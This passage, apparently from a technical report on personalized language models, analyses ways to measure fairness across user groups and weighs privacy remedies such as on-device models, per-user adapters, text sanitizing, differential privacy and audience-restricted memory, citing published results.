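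The second measure guarantees that any group containing at least a tenth of the users has an average gain of at least $T$, because even a group made up entirely of the worst-served users would average no less. If $T$ is 0.010 and the overall average is 0.032, every group of that size gains at least 0.010 on average, including groups nobody has tested. This also applies to groups defined by several characteristics, such as older women who speak English as a second language, if they make up at least a tenth of the users.

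Both measures are very sensitive to noise. Suppose the profile's true benefit is 0.032 for every user, but each user's gain is measured from a single request, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.12. About 39% of users will appear to be worse off, and the worst-served tenth will appear to lose an average of 0.179. With 25 requests per user, the share who appear worse off falls to about 9%, although the true share is still zero.

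An assessor can reduce this problem by splitting each user's requests in half, using the first half to find the worst-served tenth of users and the second to measure their average gain. If those users only had bad luck in the first half, their gain in the second will be close to everyone else's. This average no longer provides the guarantee for every large group, but it does show whether some users are consistently served worse.

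Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, shows that the worst-off group can change from run to run even when demographic data is complete. Tomar trained models on US census data to predict outcomes such as income and employment, then compared their accuracy for each combination of race and sex. In 58% of the baseline comparisons, rerunning the same method with a different random seed, which also changed the data sample, changed which group was worst off. Tomar recommends publishing each result next to one from an ordinary rerun. An assessor of personalization could do the same with $T$ and report how many people are in the worst-served tenth both times.

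Wang and colleagues raise a related objection to methods that focus on the worst-served people, who may mostly be unusual cases or errors in the data rather than members of a disadvantaged group. In LaMP, they might include the "author" whose profile combines papers by several researchers with the same name. Improving the system for such users would do little for fairness.

Properties of the writing history can show more about who is losing. To study its length, an assessor can fit

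$$G_u = a + c\,\log_2 m_u + e_u$$

where $m_u$ is the number of items in the user's profile, $e_u$ is the part of the gain that the line doesn't explain, and $c$ is the average change in gain when the history doubles in length. If $c$ is 0.005, someone with 200 past texts gains about 0.017 more than someone with 20. People with long histories may differ in other ways, so the assessor should also retest the same users with shortened histories, as Sui and colleagues did.

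The assessor can also replace the history's length with the rate per 1,000 words of a language feature, such as dropped articles or a verb form typical of a dialect. Wang and colleagues note that for tools that detect toxic comments, dialect may be a more relevant category than a demographic one. If the gain falls as the rate of a dialect feature rises, developers know which kind of writing the system needs to handle better. But the result doesn't give the gap between racial groups, because many members of a group don't use its dialect and some people outside the group do.

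Wang and colleagues also discuss individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar results. An assessor could pair users with similar histories and look for large differences in gain, but it is hard to decide what counts as similar. If the matching takes dialect into account, the test will never compare a dialect writer with someone who writes standard English, so it can't detect a system that serves one of them badly.

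Measures that ignore group membership can miss serious unfairness. In the first invented case, every group member gains 0.020 and everyone else gains 0.035, so nobody is worse off and $W$ is zero. Without noise, $T$ would be 0.020 because the group happens to be a tenth of the users. If only 50 of the 2,500 users belonged to the group, $T$ would be 0.032 and the gap would be hard to notice.

These measures also cannot show who bears the losses. $W$ and $T$ would be the same whether a system harmed 250 users almost at random or did equal harm to 250 users who nearly all speak English as a second language.

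### The privacy cost of guessing

To create proxy labels from writing histories, an assessor has to infer every user's demographic traits, which the privacy part of the assessment treats as an attack. Many of these users never chose to reveal their race or religion, and some deliberately kept it private. A company that avoids storing such facts would then be storing guesses about them. In the EU, guesses about ethnicity or religion probably count as special-category data, for the reasons given earlier.

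Wang and colleagues suggest using language models to infer missing demographics for fairness tests, and call for guidelines on doing so while respecting privacy. Inference is easiest to justify when a company has good reason to suspect a serious gap and can't find enough volunteers. Even then, the company can limit the intrusion by running the proxy on its own servers, on a random sample of users, and deleting each guess once it has calculated the averages. Measures based on gain or history length should come first because they require no new inferences. Dialect features pose a greater privacy risk, because a stored dialect score can reveal nearly as much as a guess about ethnicity.

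If users are willing to state their group, adding random errors to their answers can protect them better than a proxy would. Lamy and colleagues show that this gives each person a measurable degree of privacy. For example, a user's phone could reverse a yes-or-no answer one time in four before sending it, so the company couldn't be sure of any one person's group. Because the errors are random, they would be unrelated to gain, and the formula for correcting the observed gap would be valid by design.

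This requires a much larger test. If a tenth of users belong to the group, only a quarter of the people who appear to be members are, and the factor $p + q - 1$ is about 0.21. A true gap of 0.015 would appear as 0.003, and detecting it would take about 52,000 users, with the same assumed variation in gain.

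## Limiting privacy exposure and what it costs

A developer can reduce what a writing history exposes by sending the provider less of it, keeping it on the user's device, changing the form in which the company stores it, or restricting when the assistant may use it. Each remedy protects against only some observers. For example, halving the text in a prompt does not stop a colleague from inferring things about the user from the finished email. Checking a remedy against the four leakage channels that Salha-Galvan and Xu distinguish is useful because a remedy that limits data access may not affect what people infer from an answer.

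### Sending fewer records

Most retrieval systems put the same number of records in every prompt, whether or not the request needs them. Liu and colleagues compared users' own records with matched records from strangers while developing ENOUGH, a method that chooses the number for each request. A retriever finds up to 20 candidate records. A small controller then adds them one at a time, up to ten, and stops when it predicts that another record isn't worth adding. It can also send nothing from the profile.

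The controller's training is based on a score for each selection of records $S$:

$$J(S) = g(S) + \beta\, p(S) - \lambda\, c(S)$$

The term $g$ measures how much the selection raises the probability of the correct answer compared with an empty profile, $p$ measures how much more the user's own records help than matched records from other people, and $c$ is the number of tokens the selection adds to the prompt. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.4 and $\lambda$ to 0.1. They knew the correct answers in the training data, so they could score many selections and train the controller to predict the results. In use, the controller has only the request and the candidate records.

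Sending less text did almost no harm to quality. ENOUGH's selections averaged 510 tokens, compared with 931 for the five records that Contriever ranked highest, and produced better results. With Qwen3.5-9B, film-tagging accuracy rose from 49.8% to 53.9% and the ROUGE-1 score for scholarly titles rose from 0.461 to 0.482. ENOUGH also beat all eight rival methods on every measure in six LaMP tasks, although often by a small margin. Its results were worse than using no profile in 15.0% of cases, compared with 23.2% for a fixed five records. When the researchers removed the token penalty from the score, selections grew from 512 to 741 tokens and quality barely changed.

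Users with long histories exposed more of their text per request than users with short ones, a difference the averages don't show. For users with short histories, a typical prompt included 302 tokens of their text, and the controller sent nothing for about 27% of their requests. For users with long histories, the figures were 727 tokens and 8%.

A smaller prompt slows the provider's collection of the profile but doesn't prevent it. ENOUGH selects about three records on average. If each request drew records at random from a history of 188, sending five at a time would disclose 74% of the history after 50 requests and 93% after 100. Sending three at a time would disclose 55% and 80%. The true shares would be lower because real requests often retrieve the same records. Even so, an assessor should count the distinct records sent over a month as well as the tokens in one prompt.

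ENOUGH's cost term does not depend on what the text is about. A ten-word review that mentions a diagnosis has a lower cost than a long review of a kettle. The term $p$ could add to the privacy problem because it favors records that help more than a stranger's would, and those may also be the records that best identify the user.

Whether the details that help personalization also identify the user probably depends on the task. A shopper's habit of always taking off a star for late delivery helps predict her ratings, but thousands of other people share it. The name of her village would identify her much better but would do little to predict a rating. The overlap is likely to be larger in writing tasks, because an unusual turn of phrase both improves the imitation and gives an observer something to search for. For scholarly titles, the choice of records hardly matters, since a web search for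 any one title leads to a short list of possible authors. ENOUGH also selects whole records, so if a useful review mentions the village, the name is included too.

Liu and colleagues did not test how identifying or sensitive the selected records were. *LUNAR* (2026), a benchmark that tests personalized models on logs of user behavior, offers indirect evidence, since it compares models rather than records. Models with higher personalization scores tended to protect privacy less well, but six models, including Kimi K2.6, scored above the midpoint on both. A direct test would be to run the same linkability attack on ENOUGH's selections and on equally long selections made for the same users with $\beta$ set to zero.

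A developer could also add a sensitivity charge to the score:

$$J'(S) = J(S) - \gamma \sum_{d \in S} v(d)$$

where $v(d)$ rates the sensitivity of record $d$ from 0 to 1 and $\gamma$ sets how much that matters. Somebody would have to supply the ratings, and a record that is harmless in one request may be sensitive in another. Even then, the retriever would still search the full history, so this remedy offers no protection from the company that stores it. Training the controller also requires histories from many other users.

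### Keeping the profile on the device

If the model runs entirely on the user's own phone or computer, the provider receives none of the user's data. *From Volume to Value* (2026) takes this approach, with a compact memory on the device that grows with the user's activity. The model is usually weaker, because a phone can't run the largest ones.

Salemi and his co-author designed P3 to combine a small local model, which has the profile, with a large server model, which doesn't. The two write each answer together:

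1. The device retrieves ten relevant items from the profile and sends the server only the user's question.
2. The server model drafts the next ten tokens of an answer.
3. The local model checks the draft one token at a time. It compares the probability it gives to the server's token with the probability of its own favorite.
4. If the server's token is at least 5% as probable as the favorite, the device accepts it. Otherwise the device substitutes the favorite and discards the rest of the draft.
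5. The device returns the corrected text to the server, which continues from there until the answer is complete.

Suppose a user asks for a quick dinner and the server's draft begins "Fry the steak". The local model has the user's past questions about vegetarian cooking, so it gives "steak" a probability of 0.01 and "tofu" 0.40. The ratio is 0.025, below the threshold of 0.05, so the device replaces "steak" with "tofu" and the server continues with a tofu recipe. Anyone rebuilding the system would need to check which way the threshold works, because the paper describes a threshold of zero as using only the local model's tokens, but the rule in its algorithm would then accept every token from the server.

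Salemi tested P3 on the LaMP-QA questions. A judge model scored how well each answer covered the points the asker cared about, and the table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setup | Qwen 2.5 (3 and 14 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Small local model with the profile | 0.395 | 0.535 |
| Large server model without the profile | 0.424 | 0.546 |
| P3 | 0.462 | 0.587 |
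| Large server model with the profile | 0.492 | 0.640 |

Across the three subject areas in the benchmark, P3 reached between 90.3% and 95.7% of the score that the server model achieved with full access to the profile. That sounds close to free, but the server model reached about 86% with no profile at all. A better measure of the cost is the share of the personalization gain that survives:

$$\frac{\text{P3} - \text{no profile}}{\text{full profile} - \text{no profile}}$$

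This comes to 56% for Qwen and 43% for Gemma, so the user loses roughly half the benefit of personalization. All four models are now old. A better small model could narrow the gap or make the server unnecessary for some tasks.

The local model wrote only 9.2% of the tokens, or about 23 of the 253 in an average answer. An answer took 23.6 seconds, including 4.9 on the device. The method also needs a server that can resume from a half-finished answer. Salemi left out GPT and Gemini because their interfaces didn't allow this. The requirement rules out many of the providers that a user might most want to keep the profile from.

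Salemi measured leakage with the attacks described earlier, giving the attacker P3's finished answer instead of a non-personalized one. The attacker's accuracy at picking the asker's profile rose from 22.5% to 24%, and its accuracy at inferring an attribute rose from 55% to 58.5%. These increases are 1.5 and 3.5 percentage points, though the paper reports them as percentages. With 200 questions in each test, each accuracy has a margin of error of six or seven points, so the true leakage could be zero or several times larger than measured.

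The attacks also used less information than a real provider has. The server has both its own draft and the token that came back, and a change from "steak" to "tofu" reveals more than the word "tofu" in a finished recipe. A provider could collect such corrections over hundreds of answers, while the attacker had only one answer at a time. P3 replaces phone numbers, email addresses and similar strings with a placeholder before it returns text to the server, but its filter would miss a landmark or an illness.

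The results also do not apply to writing in the user's style. Salemi avoided LaMP and LongLaMP partly because leakage through style is hard to measure. A system that imitates someone's emails would presumably have to correct the server's wording far more often, and each correction would give the server another sample of that person's writing.

Encryption could in theory let the provider run its model on a profile it can't read. Salemi notes that the available methods often slow computation more than a thousandfold and that no major provider supports them. Some companies instead process data in sealed hardware meant to keep out even its operator. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a survey of work on assistants with lasting memory, says this protection depends on whether the hardware is sound, on remote checks of what it is running, and on how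 much memory access patterns reveal.

### Storing the profile as an adapter

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) introduced OPPU, which trains one adapter per person, in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. They present it as a way for people to own their personalized model and avoid sharing their history with a service provider.

That claim holds if the user trains the adapter and runs the model on hardware they control, which requires a model with available weights, such as the Llama 2 7B that the researchers used. With a closed model, the adapter has to sit on the provider's servers, where the provider can query it for information about the user as freely as it could query a disguised profile. The researchers add that the system must not also put retrieved records or a written profile in prompts to a central model.

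Meeting that condition lowers the scores only slightly. Averaged over seven LaMP tasks, adding retrieval to OPPU improved results by 1.9%, and adding a written profile improved them by 4.6%. For scholarly titles, the adapter alone scored 0.519 and the best combination 0.526. But these figures come from the 100 users with the longest histories in each task, whose adapters had the most training data.

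Tan and colleagues did not test what their adapters reveal under attack, but other researchers have attacked similar ones. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested 15 membership inference attacks on models fine-tuned with LoRA, including five that use the original model for comparison. Even with cautious training settings, an attack reached an AUC of 0.775, which means it would rank a random training text above a random other text 77.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An attacker may not need a training text. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) describes how to detect that a model was fine-tuned on a person's writing by using other texts from the same person. Applied to a per-user adapter, such an attack could reveal whose adapter it is.

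Training on the device doesn't remove the privacy risk if the device sends anything back. In *MineGrad* (2026), an attacker who had tampered with the base model and the adapter's starting weights could recover the sensitive text used for fine-tuning. A user who downloads both from a provider therefore has to trust that provider or have a way to verify the files.

Different users' adapters have much in common. Sui and colleagues trained OPPU adapters for one group of users and found 32 shared directions of change, 0.8% of the total, that accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters. This finding led to LINEUP, which stores eight numbers per person instead of the 4.19 million in an OPPU adapter. Eight numbers can't store many sentences, so this design should make it much harder to recover a person's texts, though the numbers might still reveal a broad trait. The design deserves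 a proper privacy test. LINEUP also uses the person's history to choose among its shared components, so the history has to stay available somewhere.

Sharing adapters between users creates a different risk. *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) presents Per-Pcs, a method designed to use fewer resources than OPPU. Around 50 volunteers train adapters on their own histories and contribute parts of them to a pool. The system then runs a new user's history through the model, picks the best-matching parts at each layer and combines them. It stores only a list of parts and weights for the new user, which takes 38 times less space than an OPPU adapter.

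The researchers describe this as safe for the volunteers because each can share a small fraction of an adapter. As evidence, they report that sharing 20% of the parts worked about as well as sharing them all. This suggests that the restriction barely reduces performance, but not that it protects anyone's privacy. If a fifth of an adapter contains most of the useful information about a person's tastes, it may also contain much of the private information. Testing this would require running membership and user inference attacks on the shared parts.

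*Personalized Language Models via Privacy-Preserving Evolutionary Model Merging* (2025) comes closer to a test by measuring how similar a merged adapter's predictions are to those of the volunteers who contributed most to it. Its method, PriME, performed much better than Per-Pcs at the same level of similarity. Low similarity suggests better privacy, but an attacker might still find individual texts. *PRISP* (2026) does not rely on other users' adapters.

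### Removing identifying details from the text

Text sanitizing means editing a record before the system stores or sends it. The simplest tools replace names and numbers with placeholders, so "Dr. Okafor moved my scan to Tuesday" becomes "[PERSON] moved my scan to [DATE]", and keep a key on the user's side. Others make details vaguer, such as by replacing a town with its region, or paraphrase the whole text. Lin and colleagues point out that placeholders protect people only if the detector finds every identifying word and nobody else gets the key.

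The example still reveals that the user is having a scan. The commercial tool that Staab and colleagues tested also left in indirect clues like this. In Salemi's test, GPT paraphrased each question before the server received it, but the attacker inferred about as many attributes as before, so the clues lay in what people asked rather than how they worded it.

Sanitizing can also remove the useful part of a text and leave the private part, as happened when researchers rewrote messages in neutral language before creating persona files. A service that writes emails in the user's voice would then lose much of its value. Star rating prediction should be affected less, because a paraphrase keeps the rating and the complaint. An assessor should sanitize a sample of profiles, then measure both the personalization gain and the success of an attribute inference attack. The sanitizing tool isn't worth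 using if the gain falls and the attack still works.

### Differential privacy

Sanitizing tools offer no guarantee about what remains. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, does offer one, but for a narrower claim. It limits how much the output of a computation can depend on any one part of the data. A randomized procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

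$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

for every set of possible outputs $O$ and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one protected unit, such as a single record. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. In model training, developers usually achieve this by capping each record's effect on the weights and adding random noise. More noise gives a smaller $\varepsilon$ and a less accurate model.

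Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular review was in the training data. If we ignore $\delta$, seeing a model trained with differential privacy can raise that to at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. This limit is 73% if $\varepsilon$ is 1 and 99.97% if it is 8, so a claim that a system uses differential privacy means little without the value of $\varepsilon$.

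The protected unit matters just as much. Lin and colleagues note that if a fact appears in $k$ records, a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ per record generally becomes one of $k\varepsilon$ for the fact. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 per record, a person who mentions her diabetes in five reviews has a limit of 5 for that fact, which allows an observer to go from 50% to 99.3% certainty. The $\delta$ allowance also grows, here by a factor of about 86. These are worst cases, and a method designed to protect groups of records can do better.

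With per-user adapters, it is hard to choose how much of a person's data differential privacy should protect as a unit. Protecting everything a person has written would require the adapter to be almost the same whatever their history contained, so it would no longer be personalized. A developer can protect single records instead, which may hide one unusual review but not a style or subject that recurs in all of them. Protecting whole people makes more sense for components that many users share, such as the base model or the pool in Per-Pcs. The noise added for privacy may affect small groups more than large ones, which is a problem for the next stage of the assessment.

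Differential privacy leaves several exposures. Whoever trains the model still sees the raw records. The guarantee covers anything computed later from the trained model alone, but not further use of the user's history, so a system that also retrieves old texts for each request needs a separate guarantee for every retrieval. Under the simplest accounting, 20 releases with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 each have a total $\varepsilon$ of 10. If women in general write differently from men, a model can also infer a user's gender from a request, whether or not that user's records were in the training data.

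Adding the noise on the user's device means users don't have to trust whoever trains the model. In *PrivTune* (2025), the device runs the first few layers of the model on the user's text, adds noise to the output and sends only the noisy numbers to the provider. Each text then needs its own noise, which usually lowers accuracy more than adding noise once to a model trained on everyone's data.

### Restricting what the assistant uses

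An assistant may need a stored fact for one request but have no good reason to mention it in another. Many assistants put all their memories in the prompt as one list. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* tests sorting the same memories under headings such as health, employment and finance. A model does the sorting, and in the best version it can add its own headings, such as family.

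The researchers tested this with seven models on PersistBench, the benchmark of memories that intrude on unrelated requests. With a plain list, the failure rate averaged 56.2%. The flexible headings reduced it by 8.8 percentage points, and a fixed set of 11 headings reduced it by 5.7. With the flexible headings, models also failed slightly less often to use a helpful memory, in 20.7% of cases compared with 23.3%. So the change has little downside beyond the work of sorting, but most of the problem remains. It helped least with memories that belong under more than one heading. PersistBench also has at most about 16 memories per request, far fewer than a long-term user would accumulate.

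Leaving memories out of the prompt had a much larger effect. When the system included only memories whose similarity to the request passed a threshold, the failure rate dropped to 24.4%, but models then failed to use a helpful memory in 71.3% of cases. Of these methods, only the threshold also reduces what the provider sees, because sorting the memories still sends all of them.

Neither approach accounts for who will read the answer. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) proposes labeling every memory with its audience, the people present when the assistant recorded it. The system can put a memory in the prompt only if everyone in the current conversation belongs to that audience, or if the owner has approved an exception. Something said in a group with Alice and Bob can come up again when Bob writes alone, but something Alice said privately can't. A summary based on several memories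 can go only to people allowed to see all of them. If the system can't tell who is present, it uses only public facts.

In a test with 10,000 invented group histories, restricted retrieval put no forbidden memories in any of 200,000 prompts, while ordinary retrieval put at least one in 82% of its prompts. The restriction also improved retrieval, because forbidden memories no longer took up places among the top five results.

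The guarantee holds only if the system identifies people correctly and checks every route by which a memory can reach the prompt. It also leaves a gap for personal assistants, because every memory is available when the owner is alone with the assistant, even if the owner asks for a letter to a landlord. The landlord isn't part of the conversation, so the rule would allow the letter to mention the suspended nursing license that turned up in CIMemories. A developer could close this gap by treating the intended recipient as present.

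### What users can view, delete and switch off

The large assistants give users some control over their own profiles, but each control covers less than its name suggests. The memory summary ChatGPT shows users may be incomplete. Opting out of model training keeps chats out of future training data, but the assistant can still use them in its prompts. Turning memory off prevents that, but it also removes most personalization. Claude leaves sensitive facts out of its notes by default, which is more dependable than a setting that users have to find. However, a search of old chats could still bring up a conversation about an illness.

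Deletion is the hardest control to verify. Lin and colleagues stress that deleting a record doesn't delete what the system has derived from it, and that an assistant that no longer mentions a fact may still store it in another form. Jarin and colleagues found leftover facts in all five products they tested, which suggests that this happens in practice.

An assessor can test whether deletion works by planting an invented fact. For example, the assessor could use a test account to mention in several chats that the user's sister breeds alpacas, until the assistant starts to bring it up. The assessor then follows the company's deletion instructions, asks questions that the fact would help to answer, and searches the account's exported data for mentions of alpacas or sisters. A few weeks of new chats about farming or family would show whether the fact returns from a copy that the deletion missed.

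Deleting a review doesn't change adapter weights already trained on it, so adapters need a separate check. The company can discard a per-user adapter and train another without the deleted review, which for OPPU takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Removing the review's influence from a shared pool is harder, because it would mean retraining parts that many people use.

### Which remedy stops which observer

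The table assumes that each remedy works as designed and that the developer uses it alone.

| Remedy | Provider of the model | Company that stores the profile | People who read the answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing fewer records (ENOUGH) | sees less per request, but may collect much of the profile over time | sees everything | little or no protection | training a selector on many users' histories |
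| Local model only | sees nothing | sees nothing if the only copy is on the device | no protection | weaker answers |
| Local model correcting a server model (P3) | sees the question, the answer and each correction | sees nothing if the only copy is on the device | no protection | about half the personalization gain, and slower answers |
| Adapter on the user's device | sees nothing if the device sends nothing back | sees nothing if training is also local | no protection | training for each user, and only open models |
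| Adapter on the provider's servers | can question it and test which texts it was trained on | sees the training texts | no protection | training and storage for each user |
| Text sanitizing | loses names but can still infer traits | sees the originals unless the device does the editing | fewer names to repeat | loss of personal style |
| Differentially private training | no protection if it does the training | sees the raw records | limits what a trained model reveals about one record | lower accuracy |
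| Memories sorted by subject | sees everything in the list | sees everything | somewhat fewer misplaced details | sorting the memories |
| Memories limited by audience | sees only what the current audience may see | sees everything | blocks facts shared with other people, but not in drafts the owner requests alone | reliable identification of everyone present |
| Deletion by the user | may keep earlier prompts until its retention period ends | loses the data only if it also deletes every copy and derived note | no effect on answers already sent | loss of the deleted facts' benefit |

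## Limiting unequal treatment and reporting what was not measured

People who supply a writing history accept some privacy risk under almost any remedy, and they can reasonably expect better answers in return. Fairness therefore requires at least that no group that supplies personal data get worse results than it would without personalization.

### A minimum standard for every group

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, turned this idea into a test. They studied medical prediction models, which personalize with facts such as age and sex instead of writing histories. Let $R_g(h_0)$ be the error rate for group $g$ under a generic model, $R_g(h_g)$ the rate under a personalized model that knows the group, and $R_g(h_{g'})$ the rate if members claimed to belong to group $g'$. The model passes if, for every $g$ and $g'$,

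$$R_g(h_0) - R_g(h_g) \ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_g(h_{g'}) - R_g(h_g) \ge 0$$

The first condition is the no-group-worse-off rule. The second is that no group would get better predictions by posing as another. If either condition fails, some people have a reason to withhold their data or lie about their group.

For a language model with user profiles, the first quantity is a group's average personalization gain. The closest equivalent of the second is a comparison between a person's own records and matched records from someone else.

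In the researchers' example of screening for sleep apnea, a breathing disorder, adding age and sex to the model lowered the overall error rate but worsened results for two groups.

| Group | Patients | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
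| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

This model makes one adjustment for sex and another for age, so it can't represent an effect that appears only in, say, older women. The losses are small in absolute terms, with about one extra error among the young men and three among the older women. These errors are on the training data, though Suriyakumar and colleagues saw the same effects on test data. They also found a statistically significant violation of at least one condition in four of six medical datasets with the standard kind of model.

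The rule is easy to satisfy. A system passes if one group gains 0.001 and another gains 0.100. It also passes if some members of a group lose, as long as the group's average doesn't fall. The rule assumes that people want text that scores higher, which may be wrong if ROUGE rewards the wrong features. Checking the rule requires group labels and enough people in each group.

Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, worked out when groups are too small to check. Suppose $k$ yes-or-no characteristics divide people into $2^k$ equal groups, and the assessor wants to know whether every group gains at least $\epsilon$. If individual gains are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, no test can guarantee an error rate below $v$ unless each group has at least

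$$m = \frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\!\big(1 + 4\cdot 2^k(1-2v)^2\big)$$

people. With $\sigma = 0.12$, $\epsilon = 0.01$, $v = 25\%$ and three characteristics, that is 317 people in each of eight groups. The total is slightly more than the 2,500 test authors in LaMP's scholarly-title task, and even that may not be enough, because the formula gives only a lower limit. In hospital data on 13,337 patients, Cornelis and colleagues found that even the best test of a 0.2-point improvement in predicting long stays could be wrong more than 40% of the time. Tossing a coin would be wrong 50% of the time.

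### Erasing group signals without group labels

Some remedies don't need demographic fields, although measuring their effect on groups does. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) remove group signals from the numbers a language model uses to represent a text. Their method, H-SAL, uses the self-descriptions that people write on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to learn which signals to remove.

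For each answer $i$, the model produces one list of numbers $x_i$ for the question and answer, and another, $h_i$, for the answerer's self-description. H-SAL first calculates how the two vary together across $n$ answers:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i h_i^{\top}$$

A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, then finds the directions in the answer data that are most closely related to the self-descriptions. If the columns of $U_k$ are the top $k$ directions, H-SAL removes them:

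$$\hat{x} = (I - U_k U_k^{\top})\,x$$

In the main tests, the researchers removed 50 directions and used a simple classifier on what was left to predict whether readers had rated an answer as helpful. They averaged results over three models, and no one's data appeared in both the training and test sets. The gap is the difference between groups in how often the classifier correctly identified helpful and unhelpful answers. The table shows some of the best and worst results.

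| Site and attribute | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, reputation on the site | 11.8 | 1.7 | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Stack Overflow, country | 11.5 | 2.0 | 67.4% | 65.1% |
| Mathematics, country | 9.7 | 4.2 | 61.0% | 57.1% |
| English, country | 10.1 | 9.4 | 59.3% | 57.8% |
| Super User, gender | 11.6 | 10.4 | 58.8% | 58.1% |
| Stack Overflow, gender | 0.3 | 1.5 | 56.7% | 54.3% |

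Removing 50 random directions changed the country gaps by less than a point, so H-SAL was removing something relevant. Accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1%. Half the answers were helpful, so guessing would score 50%, and the drop removed more than a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing. The gender results are uncertain because Shao and colleagues inferred gender from display names, using lists of baby names from England and Wales.

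A smaller gap between groups may mean that everyone is worse off, which critics call levelling down. In experiments on US census data, Tomar found that one method for equalizing error rates lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both for the whole population and for the worst-off group. An assessor should therefore check each group's score before and after a remedy, as well as the gap.

H-SAL would be hard to use for personalized writing. LaMP has no self-descriptions, and using writing histories in their place would remove the signals that personalization depends on. LaMP-QA is more promising because its questions come from Stack Exchange, but researchers would first have to show that H-SAL works when a model writes text instead of choosing a label.

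### Training for the worst-served users

A developer can also change training so that unusual users count for more. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) applies this to personalized reward models, which predict which of two answers a user will prefer. It groups people by how common their preferences are, so it doesn't need demographic fields.

PAFO starts with a model trained on everyone's data and trains a further copy, called a specialist here, on each group with rare preferences. It then trains a final model to match the appropriate specialist's predictions for each user. The final model can be used without knowing anyone's group. The table shows how often each method predicted choices correctly in two datasets.

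| Method | Personal-LLM, rare preferences | Personal-LLM, common preferences | DSP, rare preferences | DSP, common preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| GPO, a personalized model | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF, another personalized model | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF with extra weight on rare preferences | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
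| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that personalization helps people with minority preferences without making the service worse for anyone else. P-RLHF's results roughly fit that description, but GPO cut accuracy on Personal-LLM by more than 22 points for people with rare preferences while slightly helping everyone else. Whether personalization helps the minority evidently depends on the method, so each system needs its own test.

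It is unclear how much PAFO would help demographic groups. People with rare preferences may come from every age and ethnic group, and in DSP the researchers assigned users their preferences. Zhao and colleagues also tested predictions of choices, not writing.

Other methods don't need groups of any kind. The survey of incomplete demographics by Wang and colleagues lists several that concentrate on whichever people the model currently serves worst. A simple version chooses the model's weights $\theta$ to minimize

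$$\frac{1}{|L_\theta|}\sum_{u \in L_\theta} \ell_u(\theta)$$

where $\ell_u$ is the average error for user $u$ and $L_\theta$ is the tenth of users with the highest error. Besides the data errors mentioned earlier, this could favor people whose writing is hard to predict with or without a profile. Training on each user's shortfall from the no-profile result would be closer to the no-group-worse-off rule.

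Methods designed to help the worst-served user can also fail. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) tested Ditto, which personalizes models that many participants train together without pooling their data. On three datasets, the worst-served participant did about as well with Ditto as when every participant trained alone, and much worse than with an ordinary shared model.

### Leaving the profile out

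The simplest remedy is to stop using the profile where it does harm. Suriyakumar and colleagues did this with a model that predicts deaths among patients with kidney injury. Adding race and sex had raised the error rate by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men who were neither Black nor white. Giving those two groups the generic model's predictions removed the harm. It also made their race unnecessary for the prediction, so leaving data out can improve both accuracy and privacy.

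A service that doesn't know its users' groups can decide how much of the profile to use for each request, as ENOUGH does when it stops adding records to a prompt. Liu and colleagues tested those decisions by forcing the system to add more records after it had stopped. One extra record helped in 18.0% of cases and did harm in 16.9%, while three extra records helped in 9.9% and did harm in 35.9%. Leaving out the profile would also restore some of the useful advice that personalized answers lacked in Wang and colleagues' PRISK tests.

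The service could instead decide for each user, by testing the profile on some of the person's past texts and switching it off if the average gain is negative. In the earlier example, where every user truly gains 0.032 but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.12, about 9% of users appeared worse off after 25 requests each, so the service would wrongly switch off personalization for them. With only five test texts, it would do so for about 28% of users, so people with short histories would unfairly lose useful personalization more often. Using the profile unless there is clear evidence of harm would avoid most of these errors, but would leave some people with a profile that makes their answers worse.

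### Dialect as a source of bias and a style to keep

A model that answers without a profile still favors some styles over others. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that texts that language models polish or rewrite vary less in complexity than the originals. *PersonaMail* (2026) warns that a model may write a polite, generic email and remove the writer's humor, casual tone and cultural references. With a user profile, a model can preserve these features, but they can also lead it to treat users unequally.

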